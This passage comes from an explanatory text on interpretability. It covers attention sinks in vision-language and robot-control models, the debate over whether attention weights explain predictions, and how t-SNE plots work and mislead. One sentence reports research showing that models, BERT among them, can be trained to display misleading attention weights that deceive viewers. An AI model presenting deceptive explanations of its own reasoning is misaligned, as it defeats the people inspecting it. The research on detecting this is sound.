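They also found that a patch can attract a lot of attention without having a long embedding, as in the second-largest DINOv2 model. Checking only embedding lengths would miss such a patch. The underlying cause is still unknown. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) likewise finds that registers reduce the number of long embeddings, but that these embeddings are not the root cause of the artifacts. According to Fesser and colleagues, registers also don't eliminate sinks, but become sinks of both kinds themselves. Attention maps then look cleaner because they leave out the registers.

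### Sinks that outrank the answer

Models that answer questions about images can have sinks in both the text and the image. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, examined ten such models on questions about small objects in large photographs. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the object being asked about and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention over the image were spread evenly. In seven of the models, sinks received 24% to 81% of the attention over the image in the layer where they were strongest.

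The sinks seem to come from the language part of the model. Two versions of InternVL use the same network to process images but different language models, and sinks took 2% of the image attention in one and 24% in the other. In all seven models, the keys of the image sinks pointed in a similar direction to the key of the text sink. When Zhang and colleagues gave that key to eight random image tokens in four of the models, those tokens attracted 91% to 97% of the image attention.

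They then removed this direction from the sinks' keys. In those four models, accuracy changed by at most three percentage points, because the sinks had contributed little to the output. At the layer where they were strongest, the sinks held 29% to 77% of the attention over the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of attention's output. Most of the freed attention went to the text's sink. Before the change, the token with the most attention was never on the object in question. Afterwards, it was on the object in 16% to 72% of photographs, because the sinks no longer outranked the object, which had gained no attention.

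This affects any program that acts on the map. Zhang and colleagues used the map to choose which part of a photograph to enlarge. For one model, the crop missed the object 78% of the time with the original map and 10% of the time with the cleaned map.

The three Gemma-4 models were an exception. In most of their layers, a token can attend only to nearby tokens, so the question's tokens often can't attend to the text's sink, and image tokens act as sinks instead. These image sinks have value vectors of normal length, and removing them changed the models' output. Deleting sinks from an attention map by default could therefore hide something the model uses.

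### The household robot

In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) found attention sinks while debugging a model that controls a simulated household robot. The robot has a camera on its head and one on each wrist. To understand the model's failures, the team displayed how much attention it gave to each part of the three camera images when choosing the robot's movements.

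The maps were almost useless at first because the same few cells lit up in every camera and every frame. The average maps of different episodes had a correlation of 0.97, and the twelve brightest cells received 31.9% of the attention over the images. The team traced the problem to the position embeddings, the vectors that encode where each patch is. One had a length of 313, compared with an average of 22. These cells stayed in the same place, unlike Darcet and colleagues' background patches, whose location depends on the picture.

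Comparing average maps across episodes takes little effort and could also have revealed the nearly identical Grad-CAM blobs on the semiconductor wafers described earlier. A high correlation can occur without a fault, since a robot's grippers often appear in the same part of the image. But the wrist and head cameras have very different views, so the same cells should not matter in all three cameras.

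The team added eight registers for each camera, some extra tokens elsewhere in the model, and an artificial sink in every attention layer. Early in training, the same cells were still bright and the registers had not replaced them as sinks. The team interrupted the training, copied the position embeddings of the brightest cells into the registers, and replaced the cells' own embeddings with the average of their neighbours'. The training error rose briefly and recovered within a few hundred steps. After that, the maps followed the objects and the grippers.

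Larchenko and colleagues did not test the changes separately, and they have no evidence that the changes made the robot succeed more often. Their published maps are also hard to compare, because the earlier one shows the robot turning on a radio, while the later one shows it making popcorn, uses a different colour scale and was made after much more training. Running the same recorded frames through the model just before and just after the edit, and plotting both on the same colour scale, would show how much of the improvement came from moving the sinks.

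## Whether attention weights explain a prediction

Removing attention sinks makes an attention map tidier, but it doesn't show whether the words still highlighted explain the model's output. Researchers debated this in 2019, mostly for recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The classifiers they studied generally apply attention just before the output, so they are a simpler test case than a transformer with 144 heads.

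### Two conditions for an explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words matter. They also argued that if very different weights would have led to the same prediction, the original weights can't be what produced it. They found that attention often failed both tests.

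Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a text forwards and backwards and produces a vector, called a state, for each word. Each state can contain information from the whole text. The attention layer gives every state a weight, adds up the weighted states and passes the sum to the output layer. The tasks included judging film reviews, answering questions about news stories and recognising diabetes from hospital discharge notes.

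They compared the attention weights with gradients, and with how much the output changed when they left out one word at a time. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For IMDb film reviews, the average correlation between weights and gradients was 0.37, which means the two rankings agreed on about two-thirds of the pairs. Unrelated rankings would agree on half. For telling baseball posts from hockey posts, the average correlation was only about 0.1. On every task but one, gradients and leaving words out agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention.

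A long review has many irrelevant words, and their arbitrary ranking lowers this kind of correlation. Jain and Wallace acknowledge the problem, but the same noise should have affected a simpler model that processed each word separately, and that model's correlation on IMDb was about 0.65.

To test the other premise, they shuffled each input's weights 100 times. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For many inputs, they found weights that fell on almost entirely different words. In one negative review, the original map highlighted "waste" and the substitute highlighted "was", but the output stayed at 0.01, a confident "negative". Shuffling that review's weights typically changed the output by 0.006. The main exception was patients whom the model identified as diabetic.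 Their predictions did change with the weights, probably because a few words in the notes are very reliable signs of the diagnosis.

### How different weights give the same output

The output layer first computes a score and then converts it into a probability. Leaving aside a constant, the score is

$$s=\theta\cdot\sum_i\alpha_i h_i=\sum_i\alpha_i\,(\theta\cdot h_i)$$

where $h_i$ is the state of word $i$, $\alpha_i$ is its attention weight and $\theta$ contains the output layer's weights. The score is therefore a weighted average of the scores that each state would produce alone. Suppose three states would produce -6, -4 and -2. Putting all the weight on the middle word gives -4, and so does putting half on each of the others. If the LSTM has spread the evidence so evenly that every state would produce -4, any weights at all give the same answer.

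Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that such substitutes are unsurprising. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights to match a single output number. They also objected that a model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with all its others, whereas Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each input, without showing that any trained model would produce the substitutes. They added that attention might provide *an* explanation without providing the only one.

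This is a good reason not to treat the map that highlights "was" as equal to the original, but the output still depended little on the weights. A developer who says that the model called the review negative because it attended to "waste" implies that the output would have been different if the model had attended to another word, and for that review it would not. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves found the correlation results convincing.

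### Four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, using LSTM classifiers on the same datasets. In the first, they gave every word the same weight and retrained the model. The F1 score hardly fell on the news dataset (from 0.964 to 0.960) or the newsgroup dataset (from 0.942 to 0.934). They concluded that these two datasets could not help settle whether attention explains predictions, since it can't explain much in a model that does almost as well without it. Attention did matter on the diabetes dataset, where the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

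They then trained eight models that differed only in their random starting point. The attention weights stayed similar across models for short film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) but varied a lot for patients without diabetes, so a substitute that differed from the original was less remarkable for those patients.

In the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter put the LSTM's attention weights into a simpler network that processes each word without using the words around it. Arbitrary weights should not help another network. In the fourth, they trained a complete second model, the "adversary", to copy the original's predictions while producing attention weights as different as possible. They then put the adversary's attention weights into the simpler network too. The table gives the simpler network's F1 scores.

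| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned itself, and the adversary's weights were much worse on three of the four datasets. Trained attention therefore picks out informative words. But this result is stronger evidence about the data than about the LSTM. The simple network receives only the words themselves, so it can do well only if the weight is on words like "waste". The LSTM's state for "was" may already contain the information from "waste", so the LSTM could do well with weights that would be useless to the simple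 network.

The adversaries are trained models that produce the alternative weights themselves, which also addresses part of Wiegreffe and Pinter's own objection. On IMDb, one adversary's weights were close to the maximum distance from the original model's, yet its F1 score was 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. On the diabetes dataset, however, pushing the weights to the maximum distance lowered the score from 0.775 to about 0.64. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that Jain and Wallace had exaggerated how easy the weights are to manipulate, but they advised caution to anyone seeking the one faithful explanation in attention. They still considered attention usable as a plausible explanation.

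### Removing the highest-weighted items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked the easier question of whether the weights show which states matter to the output layer, and set aside whether a state still represents its own word. They set a state's weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed.

One study used models that assign attention weights to whole sentences, and compared removing the highest-weighted sentence with removing a random one. When only one of the two removals changed the decision, it was usually that of the highest-weighted sentence, so the weights carried some information about which sentences mattered. But in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. Several sentences in a document often point to the same answer, so the model can reach the same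 decision without any one of them.

They then removed items in order of attention weight, highest first, until the decision changed. Ranking the items by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight usually required fewer removals. In every model with a layer that mixed information between words or sentences, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals for at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did. In some models that weighed individual words, the decision changed only after most of the words had been removed.

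These late changes fit the idea that an LSTM spreads evidence across its states. Decisions changed sooner in Serrano and Smith's models that mixed only neighbouring words, and sooner still in those with no mixing. In the models without mixing, attention ranked words about as well as gradients did, or better. An attention map is therefore most trustworthy when each position represents only its own word, which is seldom true of the models people want to explain.

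Attention was at a disadvantage in this comparison because its weights have no sign, so they don't show whether a word supports or opposes a prediction. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a review that calls a film great and adds that it is too bad it isn't available on home video. The highest weights were on "great", "too" and "bad". Removing "bad" would probably make the model more confident in a positive prediction, so the word could matter to the model and still be a poor choice to remove first.

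### What carries over to transformers

Vashishth and colleagues argued that the negative results depended on the task. When a recurrent model classifies a single text, it computes each word's weight by comparing the word's state with a fixed vector, so attention works much like a gate that scales each word's contribution. When the task involves two texts, the weights on one text depend on the other.

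They compared the two kinds of task by training models with the attention weights held equal. Accuracy in classifying single texts fell by about half a percentage point on average. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, it fell from 75.7% to about 34%, roughly what guessing among three labels would give. In these models, the classifier receives only a weighted sum of the first sentence's states, so the second sentence can influence the answer only through the weights, and equal weights remove that influence. The drop therefore shows that the model needed the attention mechanism, but not that the highlighted words explain a particular answer.

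Whether people find the highest-weighted words relevant is a separate question from whether the model needs those weights to predict correctly. Vashishth and colleagues asked human judges whether the three highest-weighted words in each text were relevant to the prediction. For film reviews, the judges said yes 84% of the time. After the researchers shuffled the weights, the judges said yes only 12% of the time, but the model's accuracy fell only from 91% to 84%. For questions about short stories, shuffling lowered accuracy from 98% to 24%.

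Shuffling the attention weights in BERT and in a translation transformer substantially hurt performance, even on single texts. Transformers therefore depend on their attention weights more than recurrent text classifiers do, and one can't simply apply Jain and Wallace's result to them. But shuffling all the weights in a layer is a crude intervention. Experiments reviewed by Kadem and Zheng removed BERT's heads one at a time and found that most contributed little, so a transformer can depend on attention as a whole and still work without almost any single map.

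The problem of mixing also applies to transformers, because their layers mix information between tokens. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta et al., 2019) showed that people can also train models, including BERT, to display misleading attention weights, and that these weights do mislead viewers. Theoretical work has not settled whether attention weights explain a prediction, according to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024).

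### Moving attention in language models

A direct test is to change the attention in a language model and see whether its behaviour changes too. Dangal and Shakya (2026) tried this in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, using four models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. They suspected that function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation marks) help a model carry information across a sentence. If these tokens are useful because of the attention they receive, increasing that attention should help the model.

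They added a constant $\delta$ to the match score of every function token, in all heads and layers, before the softmax. The highest value they tried, $\delta=2$, multiplies each function token's exponential by about 7.4. After the softmax normalized the weights, the average weight on function tokens five positions back showed a relative increase of 16% to 24%. In OPT-1.3B, for example, it rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131.

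GPT-2 and the smaller Llama model showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, with almost no net change. The larger Llama model got worse by up to 5 points, but that result comes from only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly reflects what a model does without causing it, and that function tokens matter because of the information in their embeddings.

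This conclusion is stronger than their evidence supports. They confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, but most of the distances at which they looked for an effect were longer. They report the outcome as a change in "degradation", but their only formula for degradation measures how attention falls with distance, so it is unclear how far the results concern the models' predictions. Pushing every head at once might also help in some heads and do harm in others.

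A further experiment tested behaviour by checking whether a model could recall an invented name from earlier in a text. With a gap of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above three distractors in 84% of trials, and the smaller Llama model did so in 58.5%. Average attention had fallen less in OPT (by 82%, against 90% in Llama), so the model that kept more attention on distant tokens also recalled more names, although Dangal and Shakya say the result runs against what attention would predict. Better evidence for their view is that both models recalled more names as the gap grew, even though attention fell. They mention another possible explanation for this, which is that longer gaps also put more space between the competing facts.

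*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compared a language model's attention when it obeyed an instruction not to use a certain word and when it disobeyed. As the model chose its next word, the words "Do not" received an average weight of 0.006 in both cases. The forbidden word received 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it didn't. A developer could not have told from these averages which answers broke the instruction, though a single head might still have differed.

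### The same weights under two removal methods

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested whether the tokens with the most attention are enough to preserve a language model's prediction. They averaged the attention over all heads and layers, kept the top 20% of tokens and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other examples. They did the same with 50 random token sets of the same size. The win rate is how often the attention-based set preserved the prediction better than a random one, so a useless ranking would score about 50%.

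A short film review illustrates the measure. The model gives "positive" a probability of 0.78 for the full text and 0.50 for an empty one. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" and deleting the rest gives 0.72, so these two words preserve (0.72 - 0.50) / (0.78 - 0.50), or 79%, of the text's effect. If replacement words fill the gaps instead, the probability is 0.61 and the share is 39%.

Seven models and four English datasets gave 28 combinations. With deletion, attention's win rate ranged from 44% to 95%, and only Qwen 2.5 exceeded 60% on all four datasets. The removal method made a large difference in some combinations and almost none in others:

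| Model and task | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, whether one sentence follows from another | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, the same task | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |

In five of the 28 combinations, changing the removal method moved the win rate across 55%, the level above which Basu and Chakraborty count a result as evidence of faithfulness. The choice of removal method can therefore change the conclusion, as it can with Grad-CAM's deletion scores. Where the two methods agree, as they do for Qwen, there is better reason to think that the highlighted tokens matter.

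The wording of the prompt also mattered. In a separate check on short film reviews, GPT-2's win rate was 73% with a standard prompt and 43% with a minimal one. GPT-2 was right only 52% of the time with the standard prompt and 59% with the minimal one, so there may have been little reasoning for an explanation to capture.

These results also weaken, at least for language models, Jain and Wallace's premise that disagreement with gradients is evidence against attention. In Basu and Chakraborty's deletion tests, gradients did worse than random tokens in 14 of 28 combinations, and attention did so in only four. If the two disagree about a language model's prediction, the error may well be in the gradients.

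Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether explanations that looked right to people were more faithful. For three models, they measured how much the top-ranked tokens overlapped with the words people had marked as the reason one sentence follows from or contradicts another. The correlation between this overlap and the win rate was below 0.04 in absolute value for each model. With about 400 examples per model, they could have missed a weak relationship, but a strong one is unlikely. On this task, then, the fact that an attention map highlighted sensible words gave a developer little reason to trust it.

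### Claims that need an intervention

Attention weights are direct evidence of where a head draws its information from, and some useful claims need no other evidence. Kadem and Zheng describe research on BERT that found heads linking verbs to their objects, such as "baked" to "cake", and others linking pronouns to the people they refer to. A researcher can support such a claim by measuring the pattern over many sentences and comparing it with a simple alternative, such as always attending to the next word. The claim remains true even if the head doesn't affect the output.

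| Claim | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| This head usually attends from a verb to its object | Its weights over many sentences, compared with a simple positional rule |
| Two models have different attention patterns | Their weights on the same texts, compared with the variation between random seeds |
| The task depends on this head | A change in performance when the head's output becomes zero or its average |
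| The output depended on this token | A change in the output after removing or replacing the token, compared with the effect of random tokens |
| The output depended on attention to this token | A change in the output when the attention weight changes and the token stays |
| The model ignores this token | No change in the output under several replacements, whatever the attention weight |

In the toxic-comment classifier, a high attention weight on a word for a religious group would be a reason to investigate. The developer could then replace only that word with the name of another group and see whether the toxicity score changes. If it does, the classifier depended on the word, regardless of its attention weight.

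Interventions can also miss effects. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two heads do the same job, removing either one may have little effect, while removing both seriously harms performance. The same can happen with words. If a comment names a group twice, replacing one mention might not change the comment's score, so the developer should also replace both together before concluding that the mentions have no effect.

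## How t-SNE turns high-dimensional data into a plot

Unlike a heatmap or an attention map, a t-SNE plot usually covers a whole dataset. For the toxic-comment classifier, each comment is a point in a space of 768 dimensions, one for each entry of BERT's embedding. t-SNE gives every comment a position in a plane and aims to keep neighbours in the original space close together. No flat plot can preserve all the distances, so t-SNE gives priority to the short ones. For example, 769 points can all be equally far from one another in 768 dimensions, but at most three can in a plane.

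Van der Maaten and Hinton developed t-SNE from an older method, stochastic neighbour embedding (SNE), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008). The program computes a similarity for each pair of points in the data and each pair of dots in the plot, and moves the dots to make the two sets of similarities match as closely as possible.

### Similarities in the data

For each point $x_i$, t-SNE turns distances into probabilities using a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve:

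$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

One can think of $p_{j|i}$ as the chance of picking point $j$ as the neighbour of point $i$. The width $\sigma_i$ determines how quickly that chance falls with distance. Each point needs its own width, because a width that suits a crowded region would leave a point in a sparse region with almost no neighbours.

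The user controls the widths through a single setting, the perplexity:

$$\mathrm{Perp}(P_i)=2^{H(P_i)},\qquad H(P_i)=-\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}$$

$H$ is the entropy, which measures in bits how evenly the probability is spread. If a point has four neighbours, each with probability 1/4, the entropy is 2 bits and the perplexity is 4. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.75 bits and the perplexity is about 3.4. Perplexity is therefore a smooth count of neighbours. For every point, the program searches for the width that gives the chosen perplexity. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical values. *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* (Böhm, Berens and Kobak, 2020) reports that most software uses 30 by default.

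Because the widths differ, $p_{j|i}$ and $p_{i|j}$ usually differ too. An isolated point must still pick someone as its neighbour, but that neighbour may have many closer points to pick from. t-SNE combines the two probabilities into one similarity for the pair, where $n$ is the number of points:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

This guarantees that each point's similarities add up to more than $1/2n$. Without this minimum, an isolated point would have almost no influence on the cost function, and its dot could end up nearly anywhere.

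### Why the plot uses a different curve

SNE used a Gaussian in the plot as well, which caused what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. Suppose the data fill a ten-dimensional region evenly. Doubling the radius around a point multiplies the volume by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so for every neighbour within a distance of 1 there are about 1,023 points at distances between 1 and 2. In a plane, doubling the radius multiplies the area by only 4, so if the nearest neighbours are in the right place, the moderately distant points have to go much too far out. SNE then pulled each of those points weakly inwards, and together these many small forces crushed the points into the middle of the plot and closed the gaps between clusters.

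t-SNE instead uses Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives the method its "t":

$$q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

Here $y_i$ is the position of dot $i$. The t-distribution has a heavy tail, so it falls slowly at long distances. At a distance of 3, before dividing by the sum, a Gaussian of width 1 gives a similarity of about 0.011 and the t-distribution gives 0.1. Two dots must be 9.4 apart for the t-distribution to give 0.011.

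| Distance | Similarity under a Gaussian of width 1 | Similarity under the t-distribution | Distance at which the t-distribution matches the Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.10 | 9.4 |

The last column is only a rough guide to a real plot because it ignores the sums in the formulas, but it shows how t-SNE gives more space to moderately distant points. Short distances shrink a little and longer ones stretch a lot, so if one distance is six times another in the data, it is about 26 times the other in the plot.

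### Which mistakes cost most

The cost of a plot is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$C=\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

t-SNE weights each pair's term in the loss by $p_{ij}$, the pair's similarity in the data. If two close neighbours end up far apart in the plot, $p_{ij}$ is large and $q_{ij}$ is small, so the loss is high. If two dissimilar points end up side by side, their own term is close to zero. They still add to the loss indirectly, because the similarities in the plot must sum to 1, and a larger $q_{ij}$ for this pair leaves less for the real neighbours.

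Four points are enough to compare the two mistakes. Suppose all four are equally similar in the data, but the plot puts them in two pairs, with the dots of each pair on the same spot and the pairs 10 units apart. The loss is 2.0, and it rises to 5.0 if the pairs are 100 units apart. Now suppose the data consist of two distant pairs, but the plot puts all four dots on one spot. The loss is 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3), however far apart the pairs are in the data. The loss from separating similar points therefore has no upper limit, unlike the loss from merging these distant pairs.

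The cost also depends little on how far apart the plot places points that aren't neighbours. If the plot correctly shows the two distant pairs as pairs, the cost is 0.02 when the gap between them is 10 and 0.005 when it is 20. The similarities between the pairs are practically zero whether the true distance is large or enormous, so t-SNE cannot distinguish those cases. This is why it shows local structure (which points are neighbours) much better than global structure (how clusters are arranged). Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, warn that naive use of t-SNE often misrepresents global structure. They recommend taking the dots' starting positions from a simpler projection of the data instead of choosing them at random.

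### Moving the dots

The program starts with all the dots close together and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that lowers the cost, a procedure called gradient descent. The gradient for dot $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i}=4\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{p_{ij}-q_{ij}}{1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2}\,(y_i-y_j)$$

Every pair of dots behaves as if joined by a spring. If the pair is more similar in the data than in the plot, the spring pulls the dots together, and otherwise it pushes them apart.

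Dots that belong together may start on opposite sides of the plot, with other clusters in between. Van der Maaten and Hinton addressed this with early exaggeration, multiplying every $p_{ij}$ by 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 steps. The extra attraction makes clusters contract, which leaves space for them to move past one another. Böhm and colleagues give the modern default as a factor of 12 for 250 steps. *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* (2025) describes early exaggeration as indispensable for consistent plots, especially from a random start.

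Gradient descent can still stop at an arrangement that no small move improves, even if a better one exists. Two runs from different random starts can therefore give different plots. Van der Maaten and Hinton found that the plots' quality varied little between runs and considered the differences acceptable.

The original t-SNE program compared every pair of points, which made it impractical for many more than 10,000 points. *Accelerating t-SNE using Tree-Based Algorithms* (van der Maaten, 2014) introduced a faster method that approximates the forces between points and can plot millions of them.

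### The first plots

Van der Maaten and Hinton tested t-SNE on 6,000 pictures of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. t-SNE plotted each picture as a dot and separated the ten digits almost perfectly, even though the labels were used only to colour the dots. An older method, Sammon mapping, produced a ball in which only the digits 0, 1 and 7 were somewhat separate. Most of the digits that t-SNE put in the wrong cluster were distorted, many of them hard for a person to identify.

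"Visualizing Data using t-SNE" also measures how much class information the plot keeps. A classifier that gives each digit the label of its nearest neighbour had an error rate of 5.75% on the 784 original pixel values and 5.13% on the two coordinates of a t-SNE plot, so the reduction did not make it less accurate. That plot came from a variant of t-SNE that used all 60,000 digits in the collection to compute the similarities.

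In a t-SNE plot of photographs of 40 people, ten of each, some people's photographs split into two clusters, usually because they had turned their head, changed their expression or put on glasses. t-SNE had grouped the pictures by how similar their pixels were, which for those people did not match identity. A developer who sees one class split in two should look at the inputs in each part before deciding that the labels are wrong.

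### What is proved about clusters

In *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved that the dots of each cluster contract exponentially fast into a small region during early exaggeration. This region is smaller for clusters that are less similar to the others. The theorem requires points in the same cluster to be similar enough to one another, the dots to start in a small square, and the exaggeration factor and step size to suit the number of points.

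This does not rule out two clusters contracting onto the same spot, although Linderman and Steinerberger argue that it is extremely unlikely from a random start. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, ruled it out for data that meet stricter conditions:

- Within a cluster, distances must be nearly equal. No two points may be much closer than the cluster's typical distance, and each point must have more than half of the cluster within that distance.
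- Points in different clusters must be farther apart than the typical distance within either cluster, by a margin that grows slowly with the size of the dataset.
- No cluster may be smaller than a tenth of the average size, and the number of clusters must be far below the fifth root of the number of points.

With suitable settings, every cluster then becomes visible with a probability of at least 99%. A cluster is visible if any two of its dots are at most half as far apart as either is from any dot outside it.

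The first condition holds for round clouds of points in many dimensions, where nearly all pairs of points are about equally far apart. For t-SNE to separate Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions, their centres need to be roughly $d^{1/4}$ apart, while the radius of each cloud is about $d^{1/2}$. In 768 dimensions, leaving aside constants and logarithms, those are about 5 and 28. t-SNE can therefore separate clouds whose centres are much closer together than the clouds are wide.

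The conditions on the number of clusters and the settings are harder to meet. The fifth root of 10,000 is about 6, so the theorem doesn't cover 10,000 handwritten digits in ten classes. For two clusters and 10,000 points, Arora and colleagues require an exaggeration factor far above 3,700 and far below 10,000, but the usual factor is 12. Linderman and Steinerberger recommend a factor of a tenth of the number of points, with a step size of 1. They point out that the usual factor and step size also meet their condition for up to about 20,000 points. But their limit on a cluster's final size grows with the step size. With the usual step size of 200 and their rough estimate of the constant, the limit is larger than the square where the dots start, so it doesn't guarantee that a cluster shrinks.

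Some people do use the settings from the theory. *Learning to cluster neuronal function* set the exaggeration to a tenth of the number of points and the step size to 1 to plot how a model represented neurons from mouse brains.

Both theorems also describe the plot at the end of early exaggeration, before most of the steps have run. Using their recommended settings on 10,000 digits, Linderman and Steinerberger found that nearly all the clustering had happened by then and the later steps only rearranged the clusters. But in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, Li and Mossel (2026) saw significant changes after early exaggeration in experiments with points on a sphere. The proofs therefore explain why t-SNE tends to find real clusters, but they don't guarantee that a plot made with ordinary settings is accurate.

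These guarantees also cover only whether clusters in the data appear in the plot. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, describe this as a guarantee of true positives. t-SNE can still produce false clusters, hide outliers and give different plots under different settings.

### Plotting a network's embeddings

Van der Maaten and Hinton expected t-SNE to have trouble with data that vary in many ways at once, such as photographs of faces, because distances between raw pixel values are then a poor measure of similarity. They suggested running it on a neural network's representation of the data instead. Developers now do this routinely, often more to study the network than the data.

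For the toxic-comment classifier, a developer chooses a layer, often the last one before the class scores, runs several thousand comments through the network, and saves one embedding per comment, such as that of BERT's classification token. Developers often reduce the embeddings to a few dozen dimensions first, which saves time and removes some noise. Van der Maaten and Hinton reduced their images to 30 dimensions. t-SNE then plots each comment as a dot, and the developer colours the dots by label. Recolouring them by the identity that each comment mentions takes no further computation and may reveal a grouping that colouring by label doesn't show.

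The choice of comments matters as much as the choice of layer. A network can memorise its training labels even if they are random, as Adebayo and colleagues' networks did. The last layers have to separate memorised examples by label to give them the right class scores, so a plot of training data may show tidy clusters even if the network has learned nothing useful. Comments held out of training are a better test.

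t-SNE also measures distance in a way that may not suit the network. It treats all 768 entries of an embedding alike. If one entry varies a hundred times as much as the others, it will largely decide which comments count as neighbours, even if the next layer gives it almost no weight.

### PCA and UMAP

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest alternative. It finds the directions in which the data vary most and projects every point onto the first two. It needs no perplexity setting or random start. Because the projection is linear, it mainly preserves large distances, and it can merge clusters that differ in other directions. Li and Mossel give an example with ten equally distant clusters of 100 points each, which t-SNE separates and PCA does not. The differences between the ten clusters are spread evenly over nine directions, so a plot of any two of them keeps only two-ninths of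 the variation between clusters.

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) is closer to t-SNE. It links each point to its nearest neighbours and arranges the dots to reproduce those links, using a different objective function from t-SNE's. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) report that UMAP is faster than t-SNE and arguably preserves more of the global structure.

UMAP plots usually have tighter clusters than t-SNE plots, with more white space between them, partly because the two algorithms balance attraction and repulsion differently. The extra space is therefore not good evidence that UMAP has found a clearer separation. Böhm and colleagues used t-SNE to produce a picture of the handwritten digits much like UMAP's by making the attraction about four times as strong throughout the later steps. They traced the difference to a shortcut in UMAP, which at each step applies only a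 small random sample of the forces that push dots apart, weakening the repulsion overall. Agreement between a UMAP plot and a t-SNE plot is also weak evidence that a pattern is real, since the two methods work in largely the same way.

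## What a t-SNE plot cannot tell about clusters, distances and outliers

The guarantees for t-SNE are about what plot it will produce from given data, but a developer has to infer the structure of the data from the plot. Suppose toxic comments form a small, dense cluster in the plot and harmless ones form a large, loose cluster far away. The developer cannot safely conclude that toxic comments resemble one another more closely than harmless ones do, that the network separates the two kinds widely, or that no comments are in between or far from both.

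### Sizes and gaps

In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) ran t-SNE on small artificial datasets whose structure they knew. In one dataset, one of the two clusters was ten times as spread out as the other, but both came out about the same size in the plot. t-SNE sets a separate width for each point. If all the distances within an isolated cluster become ten times as large, the widths grow by the same factor, which cancels out when t-SNE computes the similarities. A cluster's size in the plot is therefore very weak evidence of how varied its points are.

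The distances between clusters are hardly more reliable. Another dataset had three clusters of 50 points, with one pair of clusters five times as far apart as another. The plot showed this difference well at a perplexity of 50, but at lower values the clusters looked equally far apart. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities tried showed it well. Real datasets often have clusters of different sizes, so one perplexity may not suit them all.

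A plot can also show an empty gap between two clusters when some data points belong in between. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, plotted the genomes of 3,450 people from 26 populations. They point out that a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two. They advise leaving the tick marks off the axes of such plots, because tick marks suggest that a viewer can measure the distances.

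### The number of clusters

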